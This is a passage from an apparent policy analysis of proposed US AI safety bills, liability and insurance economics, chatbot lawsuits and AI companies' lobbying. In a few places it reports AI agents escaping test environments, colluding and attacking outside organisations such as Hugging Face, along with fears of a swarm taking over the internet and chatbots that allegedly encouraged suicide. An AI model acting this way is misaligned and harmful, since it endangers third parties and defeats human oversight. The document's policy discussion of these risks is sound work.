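FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. It once had the best claim to bipartisan support. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the July version, which would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and overridden some new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. The revised version no longer overrides those laws. Obernolte, who introduced the original, has not formally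 signed on to the new one, although Trahan has said the two of them are still talking.

Only SAFE deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would allow CAISI to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, which would include compute. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. In Transformer's reading, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI models design their successors with no person in charge. These powers would be highly unusual. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can refuse to approve a medicine but cannot limit how fast companies discover new ones.

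They would also be hard to use. To enforce a limit on capability growth, CAISI would need a measure that developers could not game, but tests go out of date quickly as models learn to pass them. A limit on compute is easier to check, but it loosens whenever developers find ways to do more with the same chips. CAISI would probably have to combine the two and revise both often.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stressed that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The bill also includes civil penalties for violations and new rules on liability when models harm third parties.

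SAFE's main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its measures take effect. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month he leaves office, and his successor would have to implement them. That delay is ordinary for a new regulator, which has to hire staff, write standards and consult the public, but it is very long for frontier models. Mythos Preview, whose abilities set off these events, was less than eight months old when the draft appeared. The newsletter gives no comparable dates for the other two bills.

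None of the three proposals could realistically become law in the form it had in early December. Targeted News Service dates the release of SAFE's draft text to 2 December, and Schiff introduced MONITOR a day later. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then. The three texts are best seen as opening offers to the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses and Trump will still be able to veto bills.

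### Which incidents mattered

The PHP security emergency of October 2026 came too late to explain federal decisions made earlier in the year. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. No mass attack had followed by 26 October.

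The PHP emergency therefore came after the accord and the task force and cannot have caused either, though it may have helped the bills. When the SAFE sponsors published their outline on 19 November, Beyer referred to "recent AI incidents" without naming them. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", which describes the intrusions by AI agents earlier in the year, not the PHP emergency. Schiff had made a similar complaint two months before in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he wrote of researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

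The intrusions understandably had more influence. They had an identifiable culprit, and legislators find such cases easier to deal with. In the PHP case, AI helped defenders find long-standing flaws, so people could cite it as easily for releasing strong models as against. If the PHP case supports any existing policy, it supports the June order's attempt to give defenders a head start.

The UK AI Security Institute published its newest results on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The setting favoured the models, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them some extra access. Even so, the results were a great advance since April, when Mythos Preview beat the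 small network. They came a day before the SAFE text, too late to shape it, and any influence on policy will appear in 2027.

These dates fit the view that growing capabilities keep renewing the pressure for rules. Congress had a single scare over recombinant DNA, and it faded. AI gave the administration and Congress a new reason for concern in spring, summer and autumn, and each was more serious than a prediction.

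### A step towards law, or a substitute for one?

The steps from April to December can look like a voluntary system gradually becoming compulsory. In its June order, the government asked for early access; the September accord added audits and controls, and the December meeting added dates. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. A voluntary scheme also makes a law easier to write, because the auditors will exist, the companies will already be paying them, and legislators can require what the best companies do. Schiff wants to do this with independent monitors. He welcomes the idea of companies admitting them and argues that "legislation is necessary to make this a requirement of all companies".

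In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at Biden's White House, and three months later his executive order made some reports to the government compulsory. This is a recent precedent for a binding requirement short of a statute. Congress never wrote the reporting duty into law, so Trump was able to revoke it without Congress.

The same events can also be read as a way of avoiding legislation, and Vance himself offered the accord as an alternative to regulation. It arrived just as senators were negotiating a bill with a duty of care and a power to block models. Just over nine weeks later, the only bipartisan bill in Transformer's list was a House draft with one Republican sponsor, and the Senate's entry came from a single Democrat. The accord gave senators who wanted to wait an excuse, but it may not be the reason for the lack of progress. Congress does little in the weeks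 before an election, and, as Saxena had reported, the House's AI bills had stalled even before the companies signed.

Clayton's plans could support either reading. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require the government to be involved.

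The phrase "self-regulatory organisation" has a particular meaning in finance, which Clayton knows well because he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers answer to FINRA, a private body that writes rules, inspects firms and fines them. Federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join, and the commission has to approve most of FINRA's rules. A similar body for AI would be binding governance, run by private staff. It would need an act of Congress, because otherwise an AI company could leave if it disliked a ruling.

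On the evidence up to early December, the accord has served more as a substitute for legislation than as a step towards it. In the eight months since Mythos, the administration has chosen voluntary arrangements every time, even though it had a credible legal route to compulsory reporting and companies were asking for legislation. Security fears have changed its position greatly since January, but the shift has been towards private dealings between officials and a few companies. That suits intelligence agencies, which prefer to keep what they know secret, because a public rule would have to reveal what the government was afraid of.

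But the accord is a fragile substitute. It depends on six companies keeping promises that outsiders can now check, and a serious incident at a company with a newly hired auditor would discredit it. Congress would then have three workable proposals, which would put it in a better position than in 1830, when the *Helen McGregor* exploded and nobody had one.

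## How lawsuits and insurance create pressure for rules

People can sue an AI developer for harm without waiting for Congress or the president to act. Lawsuits could lead to binding rules if companies come to prefer fixed duties to unpredictable damages. But lawsuits could also make rules less likely, because legislators who trust the courts to deal with AI have less reason to create a regulator.

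### Which harms suit the courts

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether liability or advance regulation controls a risk better:

- whether companies or officials know more about the risk;
- whether a company that causes harm could pay for all of it;
- whether anyone would sue;
- how much each system costs to run.

They point in different directions for a chatbot that harms one user and for a model that enables a catastrophe.

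| | A chatbot harms one user | A model enables a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | The developer, which has its own tests and the record of the conversation | The developer knows the model better, but officials may know more about weapons and attackers |
| Can the developer pay? | Yes, if it is a large company | Almost certainly not |
| Will anyone sue? | Probably after a death, rarely after a small harm | Perhaps not, if nobody can trace the harm to one model |
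| Cost of running the system | Courts act only after harm, though each trial is expensive | Officials must examine every strong model, though few companies make them |
| Better method | Mostly liability | Mostly regulation |

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts ability to pay and the chance of a suit into a formula. Suppose a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident does harm h. Society is best off when the company minimises x + p(x)h. But a company with assets y and a probability q of being sued will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), because it can't lose more than it owns and may not be sued at all.

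If a disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage, and the developer has $50 billion and a 50% chance of being sued, its expected loss from a lawsuit is $25 billion. That gives it a financial reason to take only as much care as a $25 billion loss would justify, which is a fortieth of the actual damage.

The weakness of regulation is that officials can't see how dangerous each company's activity is. In Shavell's model, they therefore set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for safer companies and too lax for riskier ones. Combining regulation with liability is usually best, because the standard sets a minimum and the fear of lawsuits makes riskier companies do more. But liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard if companies can pay only a small part of the harm or will probably escape a suit, as in an AI catastrophe.

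Shavell thought societies had broadly been sensible to leave ordinary accidents to the courts and regulate major hazards to health and the environment. This pattern gives some reason to expect rules on frontier models, but it doesn't explain how the rules get made.

### Why regulators replaced courts

Between 1887 and 1917, the United States moved much of its control of business from courts to regulators. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that this happened because firms grew larger, which gave them more reason to subvert the courts.

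In their model, precaution costs C per unit of a firm's scale S, so a careful firm spends C × S. The chance of an accident is P1 without care and P2 with it. A regulator has a chance p of catching a careless firm. The firm can defeat enforcement at a fixed cost X by bribing or intimidating officials, or by delaying a case for years.

Each system needs a minimum fine to make care worthwhile:

- Under strict liability, the firm pays after any accident, however careful it was. Care lowers its chance of paying by only P1 − P2, so the fine must exceed CS/(P1 − P2).
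- Under negligence, the firm pays only if it was careless and an accident followed, so the fine must exceed CS/P1.
- Under regulation, the firm pays whenever an inspector catches it being careless, even if nobody is hurt, so the fine must exceed CS/p.

A firm that faces a fine above X will spend X to defeat it. Strict liability therefore works only if X/S is greater than C/(P1 − P2), negligence only if X/S is greater than C/P1, and regulation only if X/S is greater than C/p. With C = 1, p = 0.5, P1 = 0.1 and P2 = 0.05, these thresholds are 20, 10 and 2. The table shows what happens as a firm grows while X stays at 100.

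| Scale (S) | X/S | Fine needed under strict liability | Under negligence | Under regulation | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 80 | 40 | 8 | All three |
| 8 | 12.5 | 160 | 80 | 16 | Negligence and regulation |
| 25 | 4 | 500 | 250 | 50 | Only regulation |
| 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | Nothing |

Glaeser and Shleifer prefer liability where it works, because a regulator forces precautions even on firms whose accidents have nothing to do with care. If a fifth of firms are of this kind, regulation at S = 25 is better than doing nothing only if an accident does more than 25 units of damage per unit of scale. A negligence rule avoids these wasteful precautions only if those firms have fewer accidents than the careless ones.

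The last row counts against the claim that binding governance is inevitable. In the model, enforcement moves from courts to regulators as firms grow, but a firm that keeps growing eventually escapes regulators too. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a government in that position should leave the market alone, since companies would spend money on defeating the rules and the harm would continue. Russia's anti-monopoly commission was in roughly this position in 1992. It was too weak to control the country's largest industrial firms, so it drew up lists of small firms such as bakeries, which often had to pay bribes to get off them.

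The order of the steps also depends on when a firm decides to fight. The thresholds make sense if it decides after it faces a fine, but Glaeser and Shleifer also say that the firm pays for its means of resistance in advance. It would then compare that cost with the certain cost of precaution, and negligence and regulation would stop working at the same size.

The model gives a good reason to use regulation rather than liability to prevent rare disasters. Suppose careless developers have a 0.1% chance of causing one, and careful developers a 0.05% chance. Making even a firm of scale 1 take care would then require a fine of 2,000 under strict liability or 1,000 under negligence, far more than the 100 it costs to defeat enforcement. Regulation would still require a fine of only 2, because an inspector can penalize carelessness before a disaster happens.

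But that depends on inspectors recognising carelessness. If p fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in the original example, regulation would need fines as large as strict liability does. Inspectors can easily check whether a developer has published a safety plan, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the developer looked properly for signs that its model was deceiving people.

### Railways and factories

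Glaeser and Shleifer support their model with evidence from the industries that grew fastest in the nineteenth century. In 1866 a New York court held that a railway that had started a fire had to pay only for the house next to its track, not for the others that burned. By 1900, industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 Americans a year. The families of workers killed on the job received an average of eight months' pay, and about 40% received nothing.

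Poland and the Czech Republic offer a more recent comparison. In the 1990s the Czech Republic left securities fraud largely to the courts, and its markets collapsed. Poland created an independent regulator with strict rules, and its stock market grew quickly. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Much of the American evidence about corruption comes from campaigning journalists, who wrote about the worst cases. The timing is also a problem for the argument, because Glaeser and Shleifer concede that regulation arrived years, possibly decades, after large firms had made it worthwhile. They suggest it had to wait until enough voters worked in industry, lived in cities or had been harmed by the railways. The courts' failure therefore created a need for regulators, but people still had to demand them.

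Followers of the economist George Stigler doubt that regulation was a remedy. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation to raise their own profits, a form of regulatory capture. Fred McChesney later argued that politicians introduce it to extract campaign contributions and bribes. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that big business and corrupt politicians fiercely opposed the new rules of the period. Their reply is good for factory safety but weaker for railways, because the historian Gabriel Kolko found that some railway managers had wanted federal regulation to end price wars.

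### AI companies in court

The best-known AI lawsuits concern suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms.

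Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself, which the company disputes. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests that the suit and its publicity had some effect, although regulators and Congress were also questioning the company.

More families sued in 2026. In June, a parent accused OpenAI of not doing enough to prevent a child's suicide (Washenko, 2026, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

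Other plaintiffs are suing over medical advice. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily medication from 400 milligrams to nothing before she died. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

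These cases fit Shavell's factors well, because each has an identifiable victim, a written record and a defendant with money. But the law on chatbots may develop slowly, because a settlement pays a family without setting a precedent. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that a large firm has more at stake in a small case than the damages, since admitting liability once exposes it to every similar claim. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users has the same reason to settle the cases it would probably lose and go to trial only when it expects to win.

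Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a report linked from CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A state is harder to outspend than a family, and Glaeser and Shleifer argue that defendants find it much harder to subvert a court when a powerful public body brings the case.

All these suits are about what a chatbot told its user. The AI agents that intruded on other organisations' computers in 2026 raise a different problem, because the victims may never have used the model or agreed to its terms. In October Representative Lori Trahan, the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for such third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

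### What insurers do

When companies insure themselves against lawsuits, their insurers can push them to take precautions. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, inspected boilers as well as insuring them, because it would have to pay if one exploded. An AI insurer could likewise require tests and charge careless developers more.

So far, some large insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can survive a very large loss at one client, so they are more afraid of a fault in a widely used model that harms thousands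 of clients at once.

A few specialist insurers sell coverage for AI risks, and some require an audit first. These requirements could become a private form of safety regulation, but a developer that can pay its own claims doesn't have to buy insurance. They would be binding governance only if a law made the insurance compulsory.

Exclusions could still lead to legislation, because a business that can't insure its use of AI may ask the government for help, though not necessarily for safety rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and builders struggled to finance large projects. Congress responded in 2002 by promising to cover part of insurers' future losses from terrorism, without requiring builders to take new precautions.

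### Liability law in Europe

The European Union is making it easier to sue over AI. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. When technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely.

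The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company would have to rely on other laws if an AI agent broke into its network.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier for people to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU still has both a regulatory law, the AI Act, and broad liability for defective products, which is close to the combination that Shavell recommended. But the withdrawal shows that liability proposals can fail even where governments have already agreed to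 regulate AI.

### How lawsuits can lead to statutes

A company may accept new duties if they protect it from lawsuits. It can plan for a required test or report, but damages are harder to predict because they depend on which victims sue and what juries think of them. A federal law is especially useful to such a company because Congress can limit suits in all fifty states at once. Glaeser and Shleifer note that by the late twentieth century some American corporations wanted regulation because fighting liability claims could cost them more than complying would.

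Workers' compensation, which most states adopted between 1910 and 1920, was an early bargain of this kind. Employers had to pay fixed amounts for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and workers gave up most of their rights to sue. Many states also created a commission to run the scheme, which added to the government's powers.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protected the nuclear industry before anyone had sued over a reactor accident. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, while a government study put the property damage from a worst-case accident at up to $7 billion. Manufacturers and electricity companies were reluctant to build without protection. The act required operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance, committed the government to cover another $500 million, and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of the study's worst case for property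 damage.

In the 1980s, families sued the makers of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Several companies stopped producing it, and health officials feared shortages. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 required families to seek compensation first from a fund, later financed by a tax on vaccines, that paid without proof of fault. The act limited their right to sue manufacturers afterwards, and required doctors to report certain reactions and companies to keep detailed safety records.

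These laws show that companies will accept duties in return for protection. But nuclear plants and vaccines already needed federal licences, so lawsuits, or the fear of them, shaped the terms on which those industries operated without creating their regulators. Workers' compensation is better evidence that lawsuits can lead to new public bodies. AI would need a new body, since no federal agency yet licenses frontier models.

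In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a bill under which AI developers would have had to publish information about how they trained and tested their models. In exchange, they would have been protected from some suits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who used the models in their work. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a transparency mandate.

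As first written, California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers a defence in some injury cases if an approved private body had certified their models. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's organisation, supported the bill, which did not pass that year. Its conditions for developers were stricter than the RISE Act's, because an outside body would have had to examine the model.

Other federal proposals would increase both liability and regulation. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims and federal and state attorneys general sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*. In a text from the committee, the Act's definition of harm includes financial injury and emotional distress as well as death and physical injury.

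Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate bill that would impose joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full damages from either of two companies that contributed to the harm. The bill would also fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day for not taking part in mandatory federal evaluations.

The SAFE AI Act draft contains both civil penalties and new liability rules for harm to third parties. A civil penalty can punish a developer before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't compensate victims. The bill would also require incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Those reports could help victims get compensation if they could obtain them, because a family or a hacked company can't easily sue over a failure that only the developer knows about. In Shavell's terms, the reports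 would raise q, the chance that a developer faces a suit.

Senators negotiating a duty of care in September discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would bring negligence law's idea of reasonable care into regulation. Courts normally consider whether a company took reasonable care after someone is injured, but the commerce secretary could do so beforehand, which matters most for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

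### How lawsuits can prevent statutes

Lawsuits could also replace regulation. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, courts are the better choice where companies can't easily defeat them, and they suggest that better courts may help explain why the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and other industries from the 1970s. Opponents of an AI regulator can point out that OpenAI added parental controls soon after a lawsuit, with no federal statute in force. This argument is reasonable for chatbots that harm individual users.

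The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to extend liability to catastrophes. When an AI model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If an incident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the extra damages would be about $1 billion. The developer would pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

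This proposal is an ingenious answer to the problem of payment, but it would require judges and juries to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen, and experts may disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, larger penalties also give a company more reason to subvert the court. And because the proposal depends on a warning incident, it wouldn't help if a catastrophe came first.

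Congress can also remove liability while requiring little in return. When it shielded gun makers from most lawsuits, the main safety duty it added was a requirement that handguns sold to the public come with a lock or similar device. The RISE Act would have required mainly documents of a kind that many developers already publish. Such an exchange would create a binding rule but change little about what developers do. The Senate proposal that Stan described in September combined a duty of care with an override of state AI laws. If the override also covered ordinary injury claims, victims could lose the ability to sue, while the commerce secretary might rarely use the new power.

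Congress could offer AI developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety rules. The terms will depend on how much developers fear the courts at the time. A large verdict, or insurers' refusal to cover AI, would make them willing to accept stricter duties. If Congress shielded them before then, it would have little left to offer in return.

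## Why AI companies both ask for rules and fight them

AI companies would have reasons to want safety rules even if nobody could sue them. A company that takes more care than its rivals may lose customers and investors to them, and a rule that bound every company would remove that risk. But the same company may fight a rule that leaves out a rival or costs it more than it costs others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for government licensing, then opposed it within two years.

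### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies are developing similar models. Each can be careful, spending extra weeks on testing and security, or go fast. The table shows what each company gains, in arbitrary units.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 3 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July. The dilemma is a simple example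 of a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety because each fears losing to the others.

Now suppose a public authority penalises companies for going fast, and the expected penalty is t. Going fast then brings 8 − t against a careful rival and 3 − t against a fast one, while being careful brings 6 and 1. If t is above 2, care is therefore the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. The expected penalty is the fine times the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 10 is large enough if the authority catches more than a fifth of violations. Both companies are then careful, so neither pays anything and each gets 6 instead of 3, which is why a company can sincerely ask the government to threaten it with a fine.

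This remedy is weaker if the rule doesn't cover a third competitor, perhaps because it trains its models abroad. Suppose the third company always goes fast, and that a company with at least one fast rival gets 1 if it is careful and 3 if it goes fast. A penalty above 2 still makes the first two companies careful, but each now gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get without the rule. They therefore have a good reason to oppose the rule, and the third company releases its model as quickly as before.

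Companies might also escape the trap without a law, because they compete over one model after another. Suppose each is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. A company that breaks this truce gains 2 once and loses 3 in every round after that, so the truce holds if companies value each round at least 40% as much as the one before. But it only works if each company can see whether its rival is being careful. It also fails if a company expects to win the race outright, because there would be no later rounds. And antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing on a slower pace.

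The game assumes that being careful is a disadvantage when rivals are going fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that partly offsets this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then usually take more interest in that practice. If the payoff for being careful against a fast rival were more than 3, at least one of the two companies would be careful without a law. Amodei evidently doesn't think the effect is that strong, because he wants a law as well.

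### Three reasons to ask for rules

A company may ask for rules to escape the race. It may also want to raise its rivals' costs. A $20 million test is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up, so the large company may benefit from a testing requirement even though it pays for the test too. A third reason is to replace many state rules with a single, preferably weaker, federal rule.

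George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the best-known account of why companies seek rules that hurt their rivals. The state can forbid and compel, which no company can do. Stigler argued that industries try to acquire this power as they would any other valuable resource, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. A small industry usually offers them more than the public does, as in the client politics that Wilson described. Stigler expected industries to ask for subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitutes, and above all control over the entry of new competitors.

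Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the 1930s American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where trucks threatened railways less. Regulatory capture usually means that regulation comes to serve the firms it was meant to restrain. Stigler made the stronger claim that most regulation served them from the start.

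Licensing frontier models would control who can enter the market, so his theory gives good reason to be suspicious when a leading developer asks for it. But nearly every rule helps some company, and a company that benefits from a rule may still have asked for it out of fear. To tell the motives apart, we need to look at the details of what companies ask for.

| | Escaping the race | Raising rivals' costs | Replacing state rules |
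|---|---|---|---|
| Whom should the rule cover? | Every company near the frontier | Small and new companies too | Companies in every state |
| What happens to stronger state laws? | They can stay | It matters little | They must go |
| How strict should it be? | Strict enough to change the company's own plans | Expensive for others, cheap for the company | As weak as Congress will accept |
| What does the company do without a rule? | Takes some care, but less than it wants from everyone | Nothing new | Nothing new |

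A company can have all three motives at once. The best evidence that it wants to escape the race is its support for a specific bill that would require it to do something it doesn't already do.

### Companies' positions from 2023 to June 2026

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released their models.

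All three motives can explain this reversal. OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023, when a licence would have hindered newcomers, but by 2025 several rivals had caught up. Chinese developers had also become stronger, and in the game a company stops wanting a rule that does not cover a serious competitor. In 2025 Congress was considering a halt to state AI laws, which would have spared companies those laws without requiring a federal licence. The new president also disliked regulation, so Altman may simply have told the government what it wanted to hear both times.

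Two California bills are better evidence because their terms were specific. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

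In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and follow safety plans like those many already had. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European commitments. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. The companies were friendlier to the bill that was cheaper to comply with, as one would expect whatever their motives. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is consistent with a wish to replace state laws. Anthropic's 2024 request for penalties only after a disaster is hard to reconcile with the view that it only wanted to escape the race, because such penalties do little to deter companies from going fast.

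The federal order on frontier models divided the companies again. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on 21 May 2026. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, spoke to Trump the night before or that morning. Trump then postponed the signing. Semafor reported that the three men had persuaded the White House to call it off, with help from sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk denied this, saying Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

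The draft order was voluntary, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that even an order this deferential "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". The Washington Times (2026) reported that some companies worried the draft's review period would delay their products. Trump signed a version with a shorter, 30-day period on 2 June. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, described the May draft as broader, but Lennett (2026) called the two "nearly identical". The lobbying may therefore have achieved little more than a shorter review and a 12-day delay. It is stronger evidence of companies' access to the president than of their influence over bills in Congress.

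*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, reports that a day after the signing, companies were lobbying Congress harder about the patchwork of state and local laws. The timing fits the wish to replace state rules better than it fits either of the other motives.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, among them regulatory capture and the complaint that the companies could stop the work themselves. One answer to that complaint is that, as in the game, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The objection about regulatory capture is harder to dismiss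 without knowing what rules the signatories would accept.

Amodei (2026) gave a fuller answer on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

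His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The game predicts this, because a company can let evaluators in without falling far behind, but limiting its pace would set it back unless rivals did the same. The evaluators could also make a truce between companies easier to keep by showing each company whether the others are being careful. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft responded favourably within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Nvidia sells chips to the companies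 in the race and might sell fewer if they slowed down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on the speed of AI development could protect its lead. This is a good objection to letting Anthropic write the rules, but it would apply to any leading company, and only a leading company can slow frontier development much by itself.

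Part 2 of the essay, published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the most advanced models. Amodei's proposal counts against two of the three motives. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he writes that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that mainly wanted to replace state rules would ask for the opposite. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would try to include small and new companies, but Amodei's rules would cover only those at or near the frontier, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules on smaller ones. The rules could still hurt Anthropic's closest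 rivals, but Anthropic would have to obey them too.

### How much the companies held back

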